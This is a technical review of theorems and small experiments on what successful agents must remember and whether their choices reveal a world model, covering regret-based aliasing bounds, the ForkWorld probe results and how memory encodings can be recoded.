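Nayebi calls an evaluation non-degenerate if it contains confident bets in both directions, meaning that the event is likely by at least the margin γ in a non-negligible share of cases and unlikely by at least γ in another such share. Without this condition the conclusion can be empty. Suppose the coin in the cue task came up left 99 per cent of the time. Left would still be more likely even after three right cues, so an agent that always goes left has zero regret and needs no memory. This is the constant regulator again, which Nayebi's condition is partly meant to exclude. The conclusion is also weak if the bets are close to a coin toss. At a margin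 of 0.01, c is only 0.039, so even an agent that aliases every pair may have a regret of no more than 0.02.

Memory becomes necessary only when the same question, asked under the same observation, has opposite confident answers after different histories. The aliased mass in the theorem counts exactly those cases. Confident bets in both directions are not enough. For example, an evaluation at the blank screen could test whether the episode will end after the choice, which it always does, and whether another cue will appear, which it never does. Half the bets are confident one way and half the other, so an agent that always gives the same report fails. But an agent with no memory can win every bet, because the question alone determines the right report.

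How often a test appears in the evaluation also matters. Nayebi derives a version of the bound for tests that fall into separate groups, where the limit on aliasing within a group is the overall limit divided by that group's share of the tests. For the agent with a regret of 0.03, the limit on aliased mass rises from 0.08 to 0.8 within a group that makes up a tenth of the tests. The agent could confuse most of the histories that matter for those tests and still perform well on average.

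Another corollary concerns regimes, which are hidden conditions that change from one episode to the next. The evaluation draws a regime and then a test. Suppose two histories call for opposite confident bets on a test only when they come from different regimes. The theorem then implies that the probability of the agent being in the same memory state under two regimes when the difference matters is at most twice the average regret divided by c(γ).

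The variant of the cue task in which half the episodes have misleading cues fits this pattern. Suppose practice rounds leave the agent 95 per cent sure which kind of episode it is in, and three left cues follow. The probability of left is then 0.94 if the practice rounds suggested reliable cues and 0.06 if they suggested misleading ones. Both margins exceed 0.4, at which c is 0.889. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 on such pairs can be in the same memory state after both kinds of practice in at most 4.5 per cent of draws. It must therefore remember something from the practice rounds as well as the cues.

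Nayebi reads the corollary as pressure towards persistent internal variables that track the regime, and compares them to the moods and drives that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. The corollary establishes less than that, because it constrains memory only at the moment of the bet and only for histories on which the regimes call for opposite bets. An agent could satisfy it by storing a different detail for each test, without any single variable that represents the regime.

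### A bottleneck shared by two domains

Nayebi's agent bets after histories that an evaluator has chosen. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for an agent that chooses its own path through an environment. The agent observes the full state but isn't told which of several sets of dynamics, called domains, the environment follows. The domain stays fixed during an episode, so it is a hidden task variable. Yamin and colleagues define memory as broadly as Nayebi does.

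The theorem applies to a pair of domains if, for some goal, three conditions hold.

- There is a bottleneck, a state that every sufficiently good policy in either domain reaches with probability at least ρ at a given time. The time may differ between the domains.
- The good actions at the bottleneck in one domain have no overlap with the good actions there in the other.
- In each domain, every good action is worth at least Δ more than every other action.

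Domains can have different dynamics without meeting these conditions. If one action is good enough in two domains, an agent can treat them alike without contradicting the theorem.

The proof first bounds how often the agent can choose a bad action at the bottleneck. Let β be the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, and let t be the time at which the agent reaches the bottleneck. A bad action there loses at least Δ in reward from that point on, or βᵗΔ when discounted to the start of the episode. The agent reaches the bottleneck with probability at least ρ, so if its total regret is at most ε, it can choose a bad action there with probability at most η = ε ÷ (ρβᵗΔ).

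In domain A, the agent picks an action that is good there with probability at least 1 − η. All of those actions are bad in domain B, so the agent picks one of them there with probability at most η′, the bound on its probability of choosing a bad action in B. The agent uses the same rule to choose actions from memory in both domains, so the gap between these probabilities must come from a difference in memory. The total variation distance between the agent's memory distributions at the bottleneck in the two domains is therefore at least 1 − η − η′.

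Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the agent is certain to arrive at time 10 in both domains, the value gap is 1 and the regret is 0.05. Since 0.99¹⁰ is 0.904, η is 0.0553 in each domain and the distance is at least 0.889. If the domains are equally likely, an observer who saw only the agent's memory could name the domain correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. Later bottlenecks give weaker bounds because, with discounting, mistakes there add less to the regret. With arrival at time 200 and the other figures unchanged, the lower bound on the distance falls to 0.25.

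The theorem also applies to the cue task, with left and right as the domains and the blank screen as the bottleneck. Every policy reaches the blank screen, the gap is 1 and there is no discounting. The majority agent scores 0.104 below perfect in each domain, so the distance is at least 1 − 0.208 = 0.792, which is exactly the distance for a memory that holds the majority side.

The theorem, like that calculation, measures regret against the best policy that is given the hidden variable. It also requires low regret in every domain and for every goal, whereas Nayebi requires low regret only on average.

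### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested their predictions in a small grid called ForkWorld. A four-cell corridor runs from the start to a fork, where one three-cell arm leads up and another leads down. The agent can press up, down, left, right or stay. The up and down buttons work as labelled in the normal domain, but each does the other's job in the swapped domain. The agent observes its position and its goal, the end of one of the arms, but not which domain it is in. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Reaching the wrong end, or running out of time after 50 steps, gives no reward, and each step subtracts 0.01.

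They trained six agent designs for 5,000 episodes each, with eight random seeds per design. All six learn to estimate the long-run reward of each button and press the one with the highest estimate, but they differ in their inputs and memory. One sees only the present position and goal, and another sees the last three observations and the two actions between them. Two are recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, and one of these also receives its previous action. The last two receive the domain label, one without memory and one with a recurrent state.

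After training, Yamin and colleagues recorded the agents' internal activity at the fork over 800 episodes. They fitted separate linear probes for first and later visits to predict the domain from this activity. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Agent | Success rate (± standard error) | Probe accuracy, first visit | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
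| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 ± 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 ± 0.00 | – | – |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 ± 0.12 | – | – |

The agents with memory did far better than the agent without it, but its score of 0.19 understates what an agent can do without memory. Yamin and colleagues point out that any policy that commits to one arm at the fork succeeds half the time. Their memoryless networks often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out, because training pushed them towards opposite actions for the same observation. Agents with memory still beat 0.50, but by much less, and a suitably randomized policy without memory can also exceed 0.50.

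The recurrent agent that was told the domain serves as a control. It reached only 0.78, the same as the recurrent agent that had to infer the domain. It had nothing to infer, so its 22 per cent shortfall must come from the difficulty of training this kind of network within 5,000 episodes. The other recurrent agents' similar shortfalls are therefore no evidence that they failed to infer the domain.

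The sample is also smaller than it looks. Movement in ForkWorld is deterministic, every episode starts in the same cell, and the trained agents always press the button with the highest estimate. Each network's repeated episodes with the same goal and domain should therefore be identical. Consistent with this, the success rates for each combination of goal and domain are all multiples of one eighth, as expected if each of the eight networks always succeeded or always failed. By the same reasoning, the 800 probe episodes contain only four distinct runs for each network.

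This makes the high probe accuracies less impressive. These networks' internal activity has 64 dimensions, and a linear probe can separate almost any handful of distinct points in a space that large. With identical runs, the same points also appear in both the fitting data and the test data. When the agent that sees its last three observations returns directly from an arm, its input already includes the cell it has just left. An untrained network would probably pass a similar test.

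The probe's accuracy may also come partly from the visible goal. An efficient agent returns to the fork only if its first move took it the wrong way. If it always presses up first, it returns in the swapped domain when its goal is the upper end and in the normal domain when its goal is the lower end. A probe fitted to both goals together could then predict the domain from the goal alone.

### Whether ForkWorld tests the theorem

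The theorem does not apply to later visits in ForkWorld. Yamin and colleagues nevertheless describe ForkWorld as satisfying the theorem's conditions by construction, and they interpret the probe results on those visits as the separation the theorem predicts.

An agent that is told the domain and follows the best policy for it presses right three times, reaches the fork at step 3, presses the correct button and continues to the goal without returning to the fork. The bottleneck condition applies to every sufficiently good policy, including this one, so the fork is a bottleneck only at step 3.

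At step 3, an agent without the label cannot have learned anything about the domain, because the right button works the same way in both domains and the corridor has no cells above or below it in which to try the other buttons. The agent's history, and therefore the distribution of its memory, is the same in both domains. By the theorem, an agent with sufficiently low regret would have different memory distributions in the two domains at this point, so an agent without the label cannot have regret that low.

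The least harmful mistake at the fork is to stand still for one step, which lowers discounted reward by about 0.02. The theorem therefore requires a regret below about 0.0095 in each domain, which is half that loss, discounted over three steps. An agent that guesses between up and down at the fork takes the wrong arm half the time, and each wrong turn adds two steps, so its regret is about 0.019 in each domain. Even the best possible memory would not bring an unlabelled agent below the threshold.

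Only the agents given the label could meet the regret condition in the experiment, and they can read the domain from their input without remembering anything. The probe accuracy of 0.48 on first visits reflects the layout of the corridor, not a limitation of the agents. The accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00 on later visits are consistent with the broader idea that successful agents remember what they have found out, but do not test the theorem.

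Giving one corridor cell a different colour in each domain would remove the mismatch. An unlabelled agent could then learn the domain before reaching the fork without losing any reward, and could match the agent that is told the domain. The theorem would then require its memory at step 3 to differ between the domains. The evidence can be imperfect, as the cue task shows, but it has to arrive before the bottleneck, and collecting it must lose little reward compared with a mistake there.

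Nayebi's benchmark avoids the difficulty without changing the grid, because it compares each bet with the best bet given the same history. Suppose the agent at the fork bets on whether pressing up will move it up. On the first visit it has no way to find out, and the probability is one half, so the margin is zero and either answer has zero regret.

Now suppose the agent presses right three times, then up, then down. This takes it into the upper arm and back to the fork in the normal domain, and into the lower arm and back in the swapped domain. The two histories have the same actions and final observation and differ only in the one cell seen along the way. Yet the bet is now certain to win in one domain and lose in the other. By Nayebi's theorem, an agent that aliases these two histories has an average regret of about one half on this pair, the most that any aliasing can force. The theorem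 therefore applies at the later visits, where the agents could have learned something.

However, Nayebi's bound concerns regret on particular bets, while ForkWorld's success rate covers whole episodes. In 50 steps, an agent can take several wrong turns and still reach its goal. To apply the bound, one would lead each agent through the two histories with the same goal and record which button it pressed on returning to the fork. An agent that reliably pressed the correct button after each history would have to be in different memory states, and its choices would be enough to establish this without a probe.

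## The case that a capable agent contains a recoverable model of its environment

The aliasing theorems establish that a successful agent's memory must keep certain histories apart, but they don't quantify what the agent knows about its environment. Stronger results show that if an agent is good enough at enough goals, an outsider can query it about those goals and calculate from its choices how likely each action is to have each effect. Richens and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind for fully observable environments, and several papers from 2026 try to extend it to partially observable ones.

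### From new environments to new goals

This work began with Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it has low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment, each caused by an intervention on the process that generates its data. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and therefore what would happen if someone forced one of them to take a new value. Yamin and colleagues point out that the agent in this theorem already knows which change has occurred. It has to know how to respond to each change, but doesn't have to detect it.

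The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new goals requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose a machine has a warning light and a bell that always come on together. Either the light's circuit triggers the bell or the bell's circuit triggers the light. While the machine is intact, both possibilities lead to the same predictions, so an agent can achieve any goal without knowing which is true. The difference matters only if somebody disconnects one of the two.

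### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem assumes a visible, unchanging environment with finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. It also assumes that the agent does not randomize its actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible chance, over all goals up to a given depth.

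Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door, which closes again afterwards. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. Both require pressing the button ten times, but the door must open at most k times in one and more than k times in the other. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent must commit to one at the start. It can always get back to the button and has no time limit, so the only uncertainty is how often the door will open. The agent can't influence that number, so it does best to choose the more likely option.

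If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

A perfect agent's choice switches at k = 3, and the observer divides 3 by the ten tries to get 0.3. In general, the switch comes at the median number of openings, which is close to the average, so the observer can estimate the probability from a perfect agent's choices to within roughly one divided by the number of tries. The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal, and nobody has to press the button.

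An imperfect agent may pick the less likely option, but only if the two options' chances are close enough. At k = 2, the worse option has 62 per cent of the better one's chance, so an agent with a failure rate below 0.38 has to choose correctly. At k = 3, the limit is 0.46. The observer therefore reads 0.3 for any agent with a failure rate below 0.38. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could switch one step early, and the observer would then read 0.2.

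### How accurate the recovered model is

For a transition with probability p and an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues bound the error of the reading by

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try uses two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the opening choice uses one more (Cifuentes, 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). A goal with N tries therefore has depth 2N + 1, and the bound becomes √(p(1 − p) ÷ (N(1 − δ))). This is the standard error of a success rate measured over N tries, divided by √(1 − δ).

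With p = 0.3, 100 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. If the failure rate is 0.9, the bound rises to 0.145, but 900 tries lower it to 0.048 again. Even an agent that fails most of the time must therefore reflect its environment accurately if its performance guarantee covers long enough goals.

The bound is weak for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, a hundred tries, and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating such an event as impossible.

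The guarantee also fails for agents that pursue only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that gives no bound on any single transition probability. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so the agent's one-step choices don't rule out any value. If an agent prefers one button to another, an observer can infer that the first works at least as often, but not whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

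To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, using longer recordings to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth they tried, giving it a worst-case failure rate of 1. The theorem assumes competence at every goal, so it guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth at which the agent kept its average regret to 0.04. Average competence was therefore enough for the extraction to work in these small environments.

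### Random choices and average scores

Nayebi turns that observation into a theorem. The agent may randomize, and its regret has to be low only on average over the button-pressing goals. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, which gives the expected position of the switch. For any margin γ between 0 and one half, the average error is at most

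t ÷ √N + (average regret) ÷ c(γ),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. Here t is √((1 + 2γ) ÷ (1 − 2γ)) and c(γ) is the factor from the aliasing theorem. With a margin of 0.3, t is 2 and c is 0.75, so 10,000 tries and an average regret of 0.01 give 0.02 + 0.013 = 0.033. Because c(γ) is always below 1, more tries can never bring the bound below the average regret. An agent that is good on average may be entirely wrong about a small share of the transitions.

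Cifuentes keeps the worst-case standard but allows the agent to randomize, which weakens the guarantee. For p = 0.3, a hundred tries and a failure rate of 0.1, his bound is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that does not randomize. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that picks between the two options by tossing a coin always has at least half the best available chance of success, yet nothing about the environment can be learned from its choices.

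Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most three openings in ten" covers 176 different sequences of results, and the agent has to weigh them all. He instead asks it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the door opens with probability 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to a single success (0.3), but a single success to four failures in a row (0.240). The first choice shows that the probability is below 0.318, and the second that it is above 0.276. For agents that do not randomize, the method's error is almost inversely proportional to the length of the runs.

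The recovered model predicts what will happen if the agent takes an action, but Nayebi shows that it can't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, two machines might each have two buttons, either of which lights a lamp half the time. In the first machine, a hidden coin flip determines whether the lamp lights, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the coin flip determines which button lights it. If the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first machine but not in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both machines, so no agent needs to know the difference to achieve its goals.

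### What partial observation changes

Suppose now that the button opens the door with probability 0.8 in half of all episodes and 0.2 in the other half, and that the agent can't see which kind of episode it is in. At the start, an ideal agent has to allow for both. It gives "at most four openings in ten" a probability of 0.487 and "at most five" a probability of 0.513, so its choice switches at five. The observer therefore infers that the door opens with probability 0.5, but the true probability is 0.8 or 0.2 in every episode.

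If the agent first presses the button three times and the door opens each time, the odds on the more reliable kind become 64 to 1, the same as the odds on left after three left cues in the cue task. The switch moves to eight, and the observer reads 0.8. The reading depends on when the observer asks, because at the start it reflects only training, and later it also reflects what the agent has inferred during the episode.

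Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. Nayebi explains that their proof doesn't carry over to environments with hidden variables because the chances of the two options become mixtures over the hidden states, and environments with different hidden dynamics can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth.

Cifuentes nevertheless proves that his bound for randomizing agents holds under partial observation. His theorem requires every state, including its hidden features, to be reachable from every other. It therefore does not cover the door example, where no action turns one kind of episode into the other, or the cue task, where the hidden bit never changes within an episode.

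Where the theorem does apply, the proof uses a strategy of moving at random, which an agent can follow without seeing which state it is in. Given unlimited time, the agent will eventually take the right action in the right state as often as the goal requires, and each result will have the same probability as if it had seen everything. Its best possible chance of achieving the goal is therefore the same as in a fully visible environment, and its first action reveals the transition probability as before.

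Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same. He points out that the agent does all its reasoning at the first step, when it has to work out which option random movement is more likely to achieve. Random movement is optimal only because there is no penalty for delay, and adding one might make the theorem false. His most important caution is that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state produced the same one, success would depend only on the agent's own actions, and an optimal agent would not need to know the environment. He leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from goals that refer only to observations.

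After its first action, the agent in the proof ignores everything it observes. It can therefore do as well as possible on the goals that reveal the transition probabilities without inferring anything about the current hidden state. The theorem covers partially observed environments, but the knowledge it recovers can be stored in the agent's weights during training.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead study the dynamics of the observations. They show that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of those dynamics, provided that episodes can restart. An observer testing a prediction many times has to reproduce the same history each time, and in a partially observed environment restarting may be the only way to do so. Reproducing a long history exactly can take a very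 large number of episodes, so Goyal and Yadav accept any history that leads to approximately the same belief state. This adds a small, bounded error and makes the number of samples exponentially smaller.

In the cue task, the exact sequence left, left, right occurs in 8 per cent of episodes, so an observer would wait about twelve episodes for it. Two other sequences also lead to a belief of 0.8 in left, so an observer who accepts any of the three would wait about four.

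### Bets at different odds

An agent with low regret on the even-odds bets in Nayebi's aliasing theorem usually picks the more likely outcome when one outcome is clearly more likely. For example, if half the bets have a margin of at least 0.3 and the average regret is 0.01, the agent picks the less likely outcome in at most 2.7 per cent of those bets. Nayebi calls whatever inside the agent makes this possible a predictive world model, but that model may be very coarse, because the right choice in an even-odds bet depends only on whether a probability is above or below one half.

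Nayebi proves that this limit exists with a four-state example. The agent first sees an uninformative screen, then either zeros forever, with probability r, or ones forever. If r is above one half, the agent should bet on an event exactly when a run of zeros would satisfy it. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so even a perfect agent's answers to every possible bet do not distinguish the two environments. Likewise, in the cue task, an agent that follows the majority is optimal whether each cue is right with probability 0.6 or 0.8, so its choices do not reveal which reliability it learned.

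The remedy is to vary the odds. The observer asks the agent to choose between winning if the event happens and winning a lottery with a known chance λ. An agent that prefers the event at λ = 0.75 and the lottery at λ = 0.85 has placed the event's probability between the two. The option of a certain reward of 0.9 in the cue task works in the same way, but at a single threshold. With K evenly spaced thresholds, the observer's estimate is the average probability with which the agent chooses the event. Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

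2 × (average regret) + 1 ÷ (4K²).

Suppose an observer offers a perfect agent in the cue task a choice between a bet on left and the lottery at ten thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. After seeing left, left, right, the agent prefers the bet at the eight thresholds up to 0.75, so the observer estimates the agent's belief in left as 0.8, which is correct. After three left cues, the agent prefers the bet at all ten thresholds, so the observer estimates 1, although the correct figure is 0.985.

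For an agent with an average regret of 0.01, ten thresholds give a mean squared error of at most 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. That estimate is still coarse, and more thresholds would barely improve it because nearly all of the bound comes from the regret. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 would require an average regret below 0.00125, however many thresholds the observer used.

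With these bets, the observer recovers one probability at a time, for a given history and event. To predict what happens after further observations, the observer also needs the rule for updating the probabilities. Nayebi shows how to recover this rule under two conditions. The probabilities of a fixed set of core events must summarize everything predictable about the future, and the updates must be linear, so that multiplying the core probabilities by a matrix gives the joint probability of each core event and the next observation. The observer measures the core probabilities after several histories, before and after each possible step, and solves for the matrices.

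The solution is reliable only if the measurements are accurate. With two core events, two actions and three observations, the theorem requires the bound on the mean squared error to be below 0.009 even in the most favourable case. The agent in the previous example would not qualify, because its bound is 0.0225. Nayebi considers this version practical mainly for restricted tasks that the observer can reset.

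### Decoding the memory itself

All these methods query the agent without examining its internals. Yamin and colleagues instead use the agent's memory. They introduce probe goals whose value for each action equals an average over the possible next states, so the values reveal certain features of the next-state distribution. Their second theorem assumes that these values can be read from the agent's memory with an error of at most ε. Two histories that share a memory state must then have similar next-state distributions. Some decoder can therefore approximately predict the next state from the memory and an action, with an error of at most 2ε plus a term for any features the probe goals miss.

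This result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent's memory already yields the values of all the probe goals, since such memory contains the predictions in another form. Unlike their first theorem, this one does not derive the contents of memory from the agent's score, so it can't show that a successful agent must have a model.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, the grid in which a hidden domain determines whether the up and down buttons are swapped. They trained a small network to predict the next cell from an agent's internal activity and button press. They then compared the network's errors at the fork with the errors from always guessing the most common next cell.

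| Agent | Decoder error | Error of the commonest guess |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the domain | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The drop from 0.46 to 0.17 for one recurrent agent has a simpler explanation than a model of the buttons in its memory. The theorem concerns every action, but the decoder sees only the button that the trained agent chose to press. A successful agent chooses the button that takes it towards its goal, so the goal may be enough to predict where it goes next. For example, the memoryless agent that knows the domain always enters the correct arm, so a predictor given only the goal would match the decoder's error of zero for that agent.

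The same reasoning accounts for the agent with a window of three observations. An efficient agent without the label has to guess on its first visit to the fork. For each goal, it visits once in the domain where the guess is right and twice in the other. A predictor that always predicts the goal's arm is wrong on one of these three visits, which gives the error of 0.33 that Yamin and colleagues report. The error for the recurrent agent is lower, at 0.17, but lingering at the fork or repeatedly returning to it could also lower the error by adding visits whose outcome is easy to predict. A more informative test would use the decoder to predict, from the agent's memory on a later visit, what each button would do, including the one the agent doesn't press.

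### What the observer contributes

Extracting the model from the agent's choices avoids this weakness because each goal it uses isolates one transition. But the method depends on the observer knowing that the agent is competent. Suppose an agent's first actions come from a fixed table in which the choice switches at three openings in ten. The observer infers that the door opens with probability 0.3. If the same table were used in an environment where the door opens with probability 0.6, the observer would still infer 0.3, which would now be false. The observer can justifiably treat the inferred probability as a fact about the environment only because they know that the agent performs well there.

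*How much information does an optimal policy contain about …* describes this as a change in the observer's beliefs. The observer starts out ignorant of the environment, learns that a certain policy is optimal for a certain goal, and rules out the environments in which that policy would not be optimal. If every policy would achieve the goal, the observer learns nothing. The more detailed the goal, the more the observer learns.

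Richens and colleagues discuss a variant in which the agent already has a model of its environment and acts nearly optimally by that model. The same questions then recover the model, whether or not it is accurate. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is what a necessity argument is supposed to prove.

The original theorem implies that an agent whose choices determine the transition probabilities can't be easier to learn than the probabilities themselves, since anyone who had the agent could calculate them. Training an agent to handle long goals reliably therefore requires learning the environment's dynamics, even if the designer doesn't build an explicit model. This holds for any architecture, including a lookup table. But it assumes a demanding kind of competence, and an agent could be very useful without being able to respond sensibly when asked to press a button a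 hundred times and have it work at most thirty times.

The theorem does not establish that the agent uses a model to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues claim only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. Descriptions of the result for a wider audience are less careful. The lay summary of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), states that there is "no capability without understanding". A table of first actions would satisfy the theorem, but few people would say that it understood anything.

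The theorem also does not show that the agent infers a hidden variable during an episode. The observer recovers the probabilities from the agent's first action, which the agent chooses before seeing the result of any action, so it must already have had the knowledge when the episode began. Nayebi's bets at different odds come closer to showing such inference, because the probabilities recovered from them change with the history, so an agent that does well on them must retain something about what it has observed.

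## The case that performance fixes what is distinguished but not how it is encoded

Low regret on enough bets forces an agent to keep certain histories distinct, but it does not determine how the agent's memory encodes them. We can give any agent with a memory a scrambler that rewrites each new memory state in a different code, and an unscrambler that restores the original state whenever the agent updates its memory or chooses an action. After every history, the altered agent chooses each action with the same probability as the original, so no evaluation can distinguish the two. Anything a score implies about the original memory must therefore also be true of the scrambled memory.

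Scrambling is a recoding, so it preserves the distinctions. The theorems about aliasing and recoverable models can therefore be correct, and can rule out agents that lack the necessary information, without supporting any claim about how an agent encodes that information.

### Three bits in a table

Harwood and colleagues give the clearest example of a result that fixes only an amount of information. Their agents are lookup tables from the visible state to an action, so with n states and m actions there are mⁿ tables. Suppose an observer treats all transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which table is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state and differs between at least two states, the observer gains n log₂ m bits about the environment. This is true whether the agent maximizes discounted reward, average reward or, with a minor condition, total reward over a fixed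 number of steps.

With three states and two buttons, a and b, specifying the environment takes 12 transition probabilities, two for each button in each state. There are 2³ = 8 tables that assign a button to each state. Harwood and colleagues first prove that ties for the best table almost never occur. The difference in value between two tables is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which the two tables perform differently.

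The proof then shows by symmetry that each table is optimal in an equal share of environments. If the table a, a, a is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of the two buttons in the second state makes a, b, a optimal, because it now does what a, a, a did before. A second swap restores the original environment, and swapping doesn't change volumes, so the two tables are optimal in equally large regions. The same argument works for any pair of tables. Learning the optimal table therefore narrows the possibilities to one eighth of the space, which is a gain of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

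Those three bits specify which button is better in each state, but not by how much. A table with three binary entries can hold at most three bits, which is exactly enough. An agent that stored all 12 numbers and planned again at every step would have the same policy, which would contain the same three bits. Harwood and colleagues accept this, and say that their result makes "no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal world model.

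The figure depends on the observer's starting beliefs. Harwood and colleagues prove it for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, and show that no prior can give more than n log₂ m bits on average. A lopsided prior gives less. If the observer thinks that a, a, a is optimal with probability 0.93, and gives each of the other seven tables a probability of 0.01, learning the answer gives only 0.56 bits on average.

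### One score, several memories

An agent in the cue task has to infer something during the episode, unlike the agents that Harwood and colleagues study, but several different memories could produce its score. The table below adds the entropy of each memory, the average number of bits needed to record its state.

| Memory at the blank screen | Memory states | Entropy (bits) | Information about the hidden bit | Best score |
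|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority side | 2 | 1.00 | 0.518 | 0.896 |
| The full belief | 4 | 2.00 | 0.594 | 0.896 |
| All three cues in order | 8 | 2.76 | 0.594 | 0.896 |

Bets at other odds can force the agent to keep the full belief, as the option of a guaranteed reward of 0.9 showed. Whether the cues agreed affects the right decision only when the guaranteed reward, λ, is between 0.8 and 0.985. In that range, an agent that remembers only the majority side loses at most 0.046 relative to one with the full belief, with the largest loss at λ = 0.896.

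If λ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average loss is only 0.004. Varying the odds therefore puts little pressure on the agent unless the evaluation concentrates on the odds that matter or measures regret very precisely.

Even an agent that handles all these bets perfectly need not store a probability. With a single possible certain reward of 0.9, it could store a plan for each case:

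- after three left cues, go left whether or not the certain reward is available;
- after two left cues and one right, go left if the reward is unavailable and take it otherwise;
- after one left cue and two right, go right if the reward is unavailable and take it otherwise;
- after three right cues, go right in both cases.

These four plans separate the histories exactly as the four beliefs do. In the original task, where the agent faces only one question, the plan is a single action. An agent that reaches the blank screen storing only "go left" or "go right" meets all the information bounds and satisfies the aliasing theorem. The agent therefore needs to store only its chosen action to achieve the score.

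Earlier in the episode, the agent needs a conditional plan. After two cues, it can store "go left", "go right" or "follow the next cue". An observer could describe the agent as remembering evidence about the bit or as remembering what to do next, and the theorems support both descriptions equally.

### When two memories must match

Nayebi identifies a case in which performance does determine which histories share a memory state. Fix a margin γ, and for each history write down the right answer to every bet in the evaluation, marking a bet as "too close" if its margin is below γ. Nayebi's fifth corollary makes three assumptions about two agents:

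- the regret of both agents goes to zero;
- histories with the same list of answers share a memory state in each agent;
- whenever two histories have different lists, the evaluation includes a bet on which they call for opposite answers, each with a margin of at least γ.

The last assumption means that an agent with vanishing regret cannot merge histories with different lists. The middle assumption means that neither agent separates histories with the same list. Each agent's memory therefore groups histories exactly as the lists do, so a reversible translation maps one agent's memory states to the other's.

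In the cue task with a margin of 0.3, the bets are on whether the bit is left and whether it is right. The lists depend only on the majority side, so the corollary applies to two agents that remember only this side. If one of them also remembers the order of the cues, its memory still determines the other's, but not vice versa. At a margin of 0.4 the corollary doesn't apply, because three left cues give a confident answer and two left cues give "too close". The lists differ in these two cases, but no bet calls for opposite answers.

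Nayebi suggests that the corollary could help explain why networks trained separately on similar tasks often develop similar internal activity. For that explanation to work, something other than the score must remove distinctions the tasks don't require, because keeping them doesn't lower the score in these evaluations.

### How little a recoding preserves

Even when two memories match up to recoding, their parts may have nothing in common. Suppose the screen has a red or blue border, chosen at random in each episode and unrelated to the hidden bit. An agent uses the border colour as a key. It stores the key in one unit and the exclusive-or of the key and the majority side in another. The exclusive-or of two binary values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

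Neither unit alone carries any information about the hidden bit. If the first unit reads 1, the majority is equally likely to have been right with a red border or left with a blue one. Together, the units determine the majority side and carry the full 0.518 bits. The agent compares them and scores 0.896. A probe that can only apply a threshold to a weighted sum of the unit values gets the majority side right for at most three of the four combinations. It would then identify the hidden bit with probability 0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.104 = 0.698. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

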